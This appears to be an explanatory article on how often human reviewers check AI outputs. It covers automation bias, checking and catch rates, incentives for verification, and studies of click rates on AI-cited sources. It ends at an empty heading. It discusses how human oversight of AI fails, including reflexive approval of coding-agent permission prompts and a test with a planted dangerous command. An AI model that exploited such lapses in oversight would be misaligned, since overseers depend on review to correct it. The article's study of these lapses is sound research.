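# How much checking human reviewers do on AI outputs

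## What counts as checking, and how it is measured

Human review of AI output means having a person look over what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The output might be a summary, a reading of a medical scan, a label in a dataset or a command that a program proposes to run. Companies and hospitals rely on it, and many safety arrangements for AI depend on reviewers looking carefully. Psychologists were studying how well people supervise automatic systems long before chatbots existed, at first mostly in aviation. Other researchers have since extended this work to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of this research measures how often people check, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a check.

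For example, a manager at a city transport office might have to approve a two-page briefing written by an AI system before it goes to the council. It includes the claim that bus ridership fell 12% last year, with a link to the bus operator's annual report. The claim is wrong. Weekend trips fell 12%, but total ridership fell 2%.

To stop this error, the manager has to complete four steps. First, she has to decide to check the figure rather than sign because the page seems plausible. Second, she has to open the annual report and find the right table. Third, she has to recognise that the figure is wrong, which is hard because 12% does appear in the table and anyone skimming for that number will find it. Fourth, she has to act on the problem, such as by changing the figure or sending the briefing back. People do fail at this last step. The manager might let the error stand because it's ten to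 five, the council meets tomorrow and ridership did go down.

### The arithmetic of a check

The manager is a reviewer, meaning anyone who is supposed to judge an AI output before its use. That covers professionals and ordinary chatbot users, and also people who approve the actions of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands). Three rates describe what a reviewer does, and a fourth follows from them:

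- The **checking rate**, *v*, is the share of outputs for which the reviewer consults evidence beyond the output itself. It takes in the first two steps, deciding to look and opening the evidence.
- The **detection rate**, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong, among those she checked.
- The **correction rate**, *a*, is the share of recognised errors that she then corrects, rejects or reports.
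- The **catch rate**, *c*, is the share of all wrong outputs that review stops: *c = v × d × a*.

Rereading the briefing slowly doesn't count towards *v*, however conscientious it feels, since nothing on the page would give the mistake away.

Suppose 100 wrong figures turn up in the office's briefings over a year, with *v* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8. The manager consults the source for 60 of them, recognises 30 as wrong and corrects 24. So *c* is only 24%, although each of the three rates is at least 50%, and 76 wrong figures reach the council. If she checked every figure and nothing else changed, *c* would rise only to 40%. Perfect detection alone would bring it to 48%, and perfect correction alone would bring it to 30%. An intervention that makes people check more can therefore leave most errors uncorrected, and a study that measures only checking can't show that errors fell.

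The multiplication is exact only if *v* is the checking rate for the wrong outputs. A manager who looks up whatever seems odd will check wrong figures more often than right ones if the errors look odd. She may check errors that look ordinary less often than the average figure. The formula also leaves out errors that a reviewer spots from her own knowledge, without looking anything up. If the manager recognised one in ten of the 40 errors she didn't check, and corrected those at the same rate of 0.8, she would stop about three more.

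### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

The best-known account of why people skip the evidence comes from aviation research. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios designed to allow automation-related errors. They use "automation bias" to mean relying on the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for staying alert and working through the available information. People with this bias follow an automated suggestion instead of seeking and weighing the evidence themselves.

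Two kinds of error result. An omission error happens when somebody misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. A commission error happens when somebody follows the aid's advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other instruments. The manager who approves the 12% figure commits a commission error. If the operator had changed how it counts trips, and the AI system had left that out of the briefing, she would have made an omission error by not noticing the gap.

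In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates steered a symbol with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

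Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or about two in three, and only one person followed none. They did this even though accurate gauges were on the same screen and they underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Still, they did better overall than the group without the aid, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, which is a fair reason to install such aids. The participants were students who also had to attend to a joystick task, so the exact rates shouldn't be generalized far. The important finding for later sections is that the aid improved overall results but introduced errors that people working unaided hardly ever made.

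The experiment can't show which step failed. Skitka recorded responses, and the same button press could come from a participant who never looked at the gauge (a failure in *v*) or from one who saw it and followed the aid anyway (a failure in *d*). She treated these as rival explanations of commission errors and ran further studies to distinguish them, making the automated and non-automated information equally prominent.

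People often confuse complacency and overreliance with automation bias. Complacency means becoming less watchful of a system that has usually been right, and it can set in while every output is still correct. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. The terms are used loosely, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, call over-reliance the central concern of automation bias. They are still worth separating, because a manager can be complacent for a year without overrelying if the briefings happen to contain no errors. She can also overrely after a real check, if she opens the annual report, sees 12% in the table and signs a briefing that is still wrong.

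Most research on language models judges people's reliance on AI by the outcome. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that studies usually infer overreliance from whether people adopt the AI's wrong answers, and so miss how they reached their decisions. Outcome measures also count it as appropriate reliance when someone accepts ten correct answers without opening a source, because that person has made no mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore recommends tracking clicks on sources, since little verification combined with heavy reliance may signal a problem that the standard metrics miss.

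### Clicks, time, approvals and planted errors

Clicks and page visits come closest to recording *v*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbot searches, logs how many web addresses a participant visited before answering each question, whether the answer was right, and whether it matched the chatbot's. Such a log can overstate checking, since opening a page isn't the same as reading it. It can also understate checking, since a reviewer who phones the bus operator has consulted evidence without leaving a click. However, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that clicks on references stayed below 25% on every chatbot platform tested, and phone calls are unlikely to make up much of the difference.

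Time on screen is easy to collect but is weaker evidence of checking. If the manager approves the briefing eight seconds after opening it, she can't have found the right table in the annual report, so very short times set an upper limit on *v*. Long times are hard to interpret, because a manager who had the document open for four minutes may have been comparing figures carefully or may have been away from her desk.

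The approval rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer accepts. Organisations often have this figure because their software records every click on "approve". It is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. The following table shows four imaginary reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong outputs let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 50 |
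| Stops 24% of errors, rejects nothing correct | 98.8% | 38 |
| Stops every error, rejects nothing correct | 95% | 0 |
| Rejects one output in twenty at random | 95% | about 48 |

The approval rates of the best and worst reviewers differ by five percentage points, and the best reviewer approves outputs at the same rate as someone who decides by rolling a die. An approval rate is informative only when compared with the share of outputs that should have been rejected, which is usually unknown.

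*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts from the company's coding agent, which used to ask for approval before taking actions by default. Anthropic suspects that many users were clicking by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands were probably safe and routine. As evidence that users can say no, it notes that they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. This supports the suspicion a little, but a plan may give users more to object to than a command that lists the files in a folder. Users may see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the job, or they may simply want the job done differently. The gap between the two rates is compatible with reflexive clicking but doesn't establish it.

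Planted errors avoid this problem. A researcher or an employer inserts a known mistake and counts how many reviewers stop it, which gives *c* directly for that kind of mistake. Skitka's six wrong directives worked this way, and so did a test in which Anthropic had a single dangerous command inserted into a coding session and found that testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The result depends on the planted mistake, because reviewers look better than they are when it is obvious and worse when it is very subtle. Reviewers may also pay more attention than usual if they know they are being tested.

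You also can't tell from a low catch rate where the errors got through. Splitting *c* into its parts requires a log of what the reviewer opened and some evidence of what she recognised. The obvious way to get that evidence is to ask her, but her answers may be misleading. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people applicant scores that seemed to come from a hiring algorithm, which for some participants was ethnically biased. When asked directly, about 60% of those with the biased algorithm said they had not noticed the bias. Yet the whole group with the biased algorithm changed more scores than the group with the unbiased one. Perhaps some of them corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern, or perhaps the 40% who noticed did most of the correcting. In the first case, the answers to the direct question could badly understate detection.

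### What people say they do

Surveys cost less than any other source of data on checking, and much of the public discussion relies on them. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible). Of the 187 who used such systems, 38% said they always verify the information they get, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do.

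Taken at face value, this means that *v* is at least 38%, assuming everyone receives about the same number of answers. It would be 38% if the selective group never checked anything, and about 64% if that group checked half of its answers. Even the 38% is well above the click rates on references just mentioned, though the people and the tasks were different.

Other surveys give little support to the 38%. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time but not always, 39 people said never, and 14 said always. Those figures imply a sample of about 1,000, so only about 1.4% said they always verify. It's hard to believe that two groups of chatbot users differ this much in how often they actually check. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and their questionnaire included an example of a hallucination,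 which visibly unsettled some respondents and may have prompted others to answer as they thought a careful person should.

How researchers classify the answers matters as much as the sample. *Alignment Debt* (2025) defines a "verifier" as anyone who reported cross-checking AI outputs with any external source, so it puts a person who looks something up once a month in the same category as a person who looks up everything. The share of people who are verifiers can therefore be very high while *v*, which is a share of outputs, stays low.

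The most widely quoted figure has the opposite slant. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of people who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 workers, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The question was "At your work, how often have you…", followed by "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). Of those who answered, 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often, so the 66% includes people who rarely did this.

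The 66% are people who have relied on AI output without verifying it at least once, and more than a third of them did so rarely. Others often repeat the figure as if it described a habit. Ryser and colleagues, for example, cite it as the share of employees who "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy". The same questionnaire also asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and about 56% answered most of the time or always. The two results don't conflict, because someone who nearly always verifies may still remember an occasion when they didn't. But a writer can make the same employees look careless or careful by choosing which figure to quote. The share who reported relying on unverified output also varies by country, from 51% in the *New Zealand snapshot* (2025) to 78% in the *China snapshot* (2025), and nobody can tell from the answers alone how much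 of that difference is behaviour and how much is willingness to admit it.

Such answers probably overstate checking, even when the headline result looks bad, because people shade their answers towards what sounds responsible. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report warns that this social desirability bias may hide the true extent of careless use, although the survey was anonymous. Some respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey contradicted themselves, claiming to verify everything but admitting elsewhere that they accepted AI-written summaries uncritically. They may not have thought of a summary as something they could verify.

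The word "verify" can also cover very little checking. One respondent said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This is a sensible way to save effort, but it does very little against hallucinations, which by definition seem right. Someone who follows this rule can honestly report checking regularly while checking hardly any of the errors that matter. Stated trust is no better as a measure of checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that users can express high trust in a system without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately. Skitka's students had already shown that people with only modest trust can still follow wrong advice.

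To show that people overstate their checking, and by how much, a researcher would have to question and record the same people. The record would need to cover every output they used and the sources they opened before using it. To learn about *d* and *a* as well, the researcher would need to include some outputs known to be wrong. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. That would be a good start, but chat logs omit searches in other browser tabs, so the researcher would also have to record browser activity. Even then, the researcher couldn't distinguish a manager who checked the ridership table by asking the colleague who compiled it in person from one who never checked.

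## When a check is worth its cost to the reviewer

Checking takes time, and most of what a good AI system produces is correct. If the transport manager looked up every figure in every briefing, she would spend most of that time confirming correct figures. So when she skips one, she may be careless, or she may have sensibly judged that the check wasn't worth five minutes.

A reviewer gains from checking an output when

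*p × d × a × L > k*

- ***p*** is the chance that the output is wrong.
- ***d*** and ***a*** are the detection and correction rates, as before.
- ***L*** is the loss if an error gets through.
- ***k*** is the cost of checking (her time, her effort and any delay), in the same units as *L*.

A check saves *L* only if the output is wrong, she recognises the error and she corrects it, so the left-hand side is the average saving from one check. She should therefore check whenever *p* is above *k ÷ (d × a × L)*.

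### How a better model can let more errors through

Suppose *d × a* is 0.5, a wrong figure does £100 of damage, and a check costs £1.50 (five minutes of work at £18 an hour). Checking then pays whenever the error rate is above 3%. The table shows what happens as the office moves to better models.

| Model's error rate | Average saving from a check | Does she check? | Wrong outputs that pass | Total cost per output |
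|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £2.00 | Yes | 2% | £3.50 |
| 2.9% | £1.45 | No | 2.9% | £2.90 |
| 1.9% | £0.95 | No | 1.9% | £1.90 |

The second model makes over a quarter fewer errors than the first, but 45% more errors reach the council. The office returns to its old error rate of 2% only once the model is wrong no more than 2% of the time.

The last column adds the damage from missed errors to the cost of checking, and this total falls with each row. If £100 is the full damage, the manager is right to stop checking at 2.9%, because the time she saves is worth more than the extra errors cost. The extra errors are a problem if the damage is larger than she assumes or if somebody else bears it.

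The example assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, that all outputs look equally reliable, that every error does the same damage and that she either checks fully or not at all. It also holds *d × a* fixed as errors get rarer. In a real office some people check faster than others, so they would stop checking at different points and the overall drop in checking would be gradual. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead lets a worker choose how deeply to verify, starting with quick checks for obvious errors and moving on to slower ones such as redoing a calculation. In this model, small changes can still produce sudden jumps in behaviour, whatever the exact relationship between depth and effort. The model also includes the effort of redoing the task when she finds an error, which the simpler formula has to subtract from *L*.

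Paying for accuracy to restore checking gets more expensive as errors become rarer. If the manager earns a bonus for each correct output, a check raises her chance of earning it by only *p × d × a*. In the example, a £1.50 check would be worthwhile only with a bonus of £75 per output at a 4% error rate, £300 at 1% and £3,000 at 0.1%, and she would collect it on nearly every output whether she checked or not. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox", a result from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

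Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but if they pay only for observed accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. They propose planting errors, so that effort raises the reviewer's pay however rarely the AI fails by itself.

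### Who bears the loss

The reviewer bears all of *k*, but other people often bear most of *L*. If the council cuts a bus route because of the wrong ridership figure, the passengers lose far more than the manager does. Suppose only £20 of the £100 falls on her, as embarrassment or a bad appraisal. At a 4% error rate, a check is worth £2 in total but only 40p to her, so she skips it. She would check only if more than 15% of outputs were wrong.

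This problem is familiar in economics, and liability law is one response to it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to share liability when someone's use of an AI prediction may harm outsiders. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues) traces overreliance partly to people's incentives.

The work of checking can also shift to someone else. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a September 2025 survey of 1,150 US employees by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40% said they had received "workslop" in the previous month. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't much use. A sender who skips the check saves a few minutes, but the recipient then has to work out what is wrong, usually with less idea of where to look.

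### Telling reasonable skipping from bias

A reviewer who follows the formula perfectly will still miss errors. At a 2.9% error rate, the manager misses every error while acting rationally. Moray and Inagaki raised a related objection in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them arguing that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. But a missed signal doesn't by itself show that the operator looked too rarely.

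Bias here means checking less than a reviewer's own time, stakes and information would justify. To identify it, a researcher needs to know how long a check takes, what the reviewer stands to lose, how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer thinks it is wrong. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% may be reasoning well from a false belief, and telling her the true rate should help. If she knows the true rate and still doesn't check when checking is quick and the stakes are high, bias is a better explanation.

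*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* builds such a benchmark for a flight simulation. It calculates how often an operator should look at an automated task while doing others, and the cost of the pattern people actually follow.

It also helps to know whether people check the right outputs. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who weren't shown how uncertain the AI was checked its right and wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly. People who can't tell which answers are doubtful have no reason to check one more than another, so this result doesn't necessarily show carelessness.

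Skitka's students had less excuse for not checking. They expected the aid to be wrong fairly often, and looking at the gauges probably took only a second or two, so almost any real stake would have justified it. But a mistake in the laboratory probably had little consequence for them, and they also had the joystick task to attend to, so it's hard to rule out that even they made a reasonable decision not to check.

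### Do people respond to costs and rewards?

A cleaner test is to change the effort or the reward and see whether people's behaviour changes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this in five online studies with 731 participants. People chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. In most of the studies the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests.

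Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. This group could check the suggestion by following the route instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 squares by 50). This fits the idea that effort matters, since a small maze is about as easy to solve as to check. People accepted more wrong answers when the route was a written list ("left, left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and the list group did no better than people given no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although that group had only 15 people.

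People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was larger. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half and $0.50 in the other. Since the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, even a perfect check was worth only a fraction of a cent at the low bonus, compared with ten cents or more at the high one. The paper gives the effect as a coefficient in a statistical model, so its practical size is hard to judge. The fifth study measured how much of their reward people would give up for an easier task. They would give up about 19 more credits out of 100, or just under two cents, for a highlighted route than for a written one.

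So people respond to *k* and *L* roughly as the formula predicts. But Vasconcelos and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, and highlighting a route that runs through a wall makes checking easier and also makes the error more obvious. The improvement could therefore have come through *v*, *d* or both. Their explanations also exposed every error, which real AI explanations don't reliably do.

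### Do people check less when the AI is better?

The formula also predicts less checking when an output is more likely to be right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accuracy also improved their odds in a $20 lottery.

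People clicked the link for 36% of statements but reported using an outside source for 64%. Some of that gap may be exaggeration, but they could also search without using the link.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the odds at even. In a second experiment, other participants worked both with and without the AI's estimates. Seeing the estimates lowered clicks on the link from about 42% of statements to 37%, and average time from 48 seconds to 45. The drop was 8 percentage points and 7 seconds where the AI's estimate was above 75%, but only 2 points and 1 second where it was between 25% and 75%. People were saving effort mostly where the AI was more likely to be right, in line with the formula.

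In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua compared AI systems of different quality. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone, and knew the applicants' real scores from an international skills test. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. He gave each group a near-perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told recruiters how accurate theirs was. Recruiters had to click buttons to reveal each part of an application, so clicks are a fair measure of whether they opened the evidence.

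The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. These are approximate group averages, with adjustments for the recruiters' characteristics:

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
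| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the stronger one. The difference in clicks was small and not statistically significant, so they seem to have opened about the same evidence and thought about it for longer. Recruiters with the stronger (85%) AI took about as long as those with no AI, although the paper's title suggests that good AI put people to sleep. The difference came from the recruiters with the weaker AI, who took ten seconds longer than people working alone.

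The evidence on accuracy is also weaker than the experiment's reputation suggests. The two AI groups did not differ reliably in how many decisions they got right (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI scored higher only on a 10-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, since both AI groups scored slightly higher on average than recruiters without AI.

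### Checks that turn right answers into wrong ones

The recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time would have done better by always following it, because only about 74% of their own decisions were correct. For the figures to add up, they must have overridden good advice more than twice as often as bad advice.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern. Whenever the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. By comparison, the drop in effort did little harm. It lowered the accuracy of participants' own judgement by about 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points where the AI was confident that a statement was false. Participants were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's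 estimates and 68.9% without them.

The formula at the start of this section leaves this cost out. If *f* is the chance that a check leads the reviewer to change a correct output into a wrong one, and that mistake also costs *L*, she should check only when

*p × d × a × L − (1 − p) × f × L > k*

Even a small *f* matters, because most outputs are correct. In the manager's example with a 4% error rate, an *f* of 1% reduces the value of a check from £2.00 to £1.04, which is less than the check costs.

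The problem grows as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their participants would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which got 86.4% of the statements right with web search. If people saw its estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would send people only the 13.9% of statements the model was least sure about, compared with 45.5% for the 2024 model in the experiment. It would be just 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. These projections assume that people would treat the new model's estimates as they treated the old one's.

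Reviewing good AI may still be worthwhile. The fact-checkers were amateurs, the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and the study weighted every mistake equally. A reviewer who catches one disastrous error may be worth having even if she also spoils several trivial outputs.

### The supply of checking time

So far we have considered each check separately, but a reviewer has a limited number of hours. If the manager has ten hours a week for checking and each figure takes 15 minutes, she can check 40 figures. If the AI systems in her office produce 400 a week, *v* can't exceed 10%, even if all 400 checks would be worth doing.

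Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this limit. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gains from AI are then capped by what people can afford to verify. On this view, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on early because a person can judge their output in seconds.

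Competition pushes firms to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified, because the firm keeps the profit and others share the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink as AI takes over the junior work in which people learn to judge quality. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both systems miss the same errors.

This argument is theoretical, and its weakest point is the assumption that checking will continue to take a lot of effort. The maze studies show that a change in presentation can make a check much easier. A falling error rate also reduces the number of checks worth making, provided that people know the rate. The argument is strongest for long tasks with serious consequences, where a proper check may mean redoing much of the work.

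Figures on how much working time goes into checking come mostly from software companies' surveys. Accounting Today reports several:

- Sage found that 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% spend more than 30.
- Foxit found that executives believe AI saves them 4.6 hours a week but spend 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. Other users report saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes, which is a net loss of about a quarter of an hour.
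- Workday estimated that 37% of the time saved by AI goes on correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output.

The Foxit figures are the most useful because they compare time saved with time spent checking for the same groups. The Sage figures are hard to believe as a measure of checking AI alone. Thirty hours is most of a working week, and finance staff reconciled accounts before they had AI, so some respondents may have counted verification they would have done anyway. Workday's estimate covers repairing bad output, which is separate from finding it. All of these figures come from what people told companies that sell business software, not from records of how they spent their time.

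## How often readers open the sources behind an AI answer

Many AI systems now show links to sources beside their answers. Experiments and browsing data from ordinary users show that people open these links at rates from about 1% to more than 60%. The rates vary partly because people behave differently when they are paid and partly because the studies counted different things.

### An experiment that logged the pages people visited

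The most detailed record comes from *The Decision to Verify*. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot got three questions right and three wrong, and which ones it got wrong was chosen at random for each person. One question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that ran a Google search, or go to any other site. A browser extension logged the address of every page they visited.

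On each question, about 55% of participants opened at least one ordinary web page, and 62% to 64% opened at least one source, counting other chatbots and AI search summaries. The checking rate *v* therefore depends on whether a second AI system counts as evidence.

That average describes few of the participants. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and the other 54 on only some. The statistical model estimated very large variation between people in their tendency to open such pages, and none between questions. Participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, though nothing on the screen marked the doubtful answers (a later section covers displays that do).

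People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer web pages. The paper treats this trust as something participants had before the study, but they filled in the trust questionnaire at the end. By then, anyone who had checked carefully could have caught several of the chatbot's mistakes and come to trust it less. Low trust could therefore be a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

Yazan and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. 33 people said they always checked, 115 described checking under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking. Yazan and colleagues say these groups match the logged behaviour, but the numbers differ considerably. Only 54 people opened web pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 "conditional" checkers must have opened them every time or never. Far more people checked every question than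 said they did, so participants weren't simply overstating how much they checked. Some of the mismatch may be because they were asked about trust rather than how often they checked.

### Opening pages without getting more answers right

All this checking did surprisingly little for accuracy. People who opened more ordinary web pages got no more questions right.

Part of the reason is that the researchers chose topics on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in the search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The answer marked correct was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia list ranked higher. A participant could open that page, find the chatbot's answer apparently confirmed and move on, like the transport manager who sees 12%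 in the ridership table. Questions built this way were bound to produce a low detection rate *d*.

Another reason, Yazan and colleagues suggest, is that people accepted the first source that agreed with the chatbot. This is also plausible, because the median participant opened only one ordinary page per question. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the extension recorded which pages people visited but not what they read there.

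People who consulted other AI systems got more answers right, and the paper recommends this as a way to verify answers. The evidence for that advice is thin. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they used more of them than usual. People who consult several AI systems may simply be better at this kind of task. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the original chatbot was right. On wrong answers, which a check needs to catch, neither AI sources nor ordinary web pages had a clear effect.

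Two other results suggest that people can judge the evidence differently without changing how much they check. Participants who knew more about terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were no more likely to open web pages, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". These participants checked about as often as the others but agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Their accuracy on those questions wasn't reliably lower, possibly because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer picked another wrong option.

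### Twelve students and nine chatbots

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers told the students to judge whether each answer was accurate but did not mention references. They recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which opens a preview on many systems, and how often they clicked on one.

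Hover and click rates were both below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5, and they often accepted answers without looking at any reference, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

Twelve students are too few to establish much more than that, and far too few to rank nine systems. One student who clicked on everything would alone raise the average by about eight percentage points. And if people really divide into those who always check and those who never do, a random group of 12 could easily include three who always check, or seven.

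The percentages are also hard to turn into a checking rate because they could be shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. If ChatGPT's 12% is a share of references, the students made about one click per answer, which might be a reasonable amount of checking. If it is a share of answers, they opened nothing for about seven answers in eight. Either way, they left most of the references unopened after being told to judge accuracy, so telling people to evaluate an answer doesn't guarantee that they will open its sources.

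### What ordinary users click on

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses field data rather than an artificial setting. In March 2025, 900 US adults let an app record their browsing. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary at the top of the page. When a summary appeared, users clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits.

Readers also clicked on normal search results less often when the page had an AI summary (8% of visits) than when it didn't (15%). They were more likely to end their browsing session straight after visiting a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

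Pew Research Center's estimate that users clicked a cited source in 1% of visits is probably a little low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, so they may differ from the ones users saw. On a phone, the sources may not appear until the user taps "Show more". But even if the true figure were three times as high, 97 of every 100 visits would include no click on a cited source.

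It's harder to say whether the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows them mostly on longer searches and questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data, controlling for the type of search and who was searching, and the gap remained. They also found large differences between people. They estimate that a person one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a result. They make no causal claim, since nobody assigned the summaries at random.

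*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's site in October and November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned readers to see either ordinary search results or the results with an AI answer above them that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The table shows what readers did next.

| Next action after a search | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
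|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited by the AI | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

In the AI group, 46.4% of searches led straight to an article of either kind, compared with 52.9% in the other group. So the AI answers reduced how often readers went on to an article, but by much less than one might expect from the Google figures. The 14.3% rate for cited articles is also many times Google's 1%.

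However, these clicks don't show that newspaper readers are keen checkers. People who search a newspaper's site usually want something to read, so many of the clicks had nothing to do with doubting the answer. Lee and colleagues also note that readers may click for detail, for verification or to fill a gap.

### How scholars check

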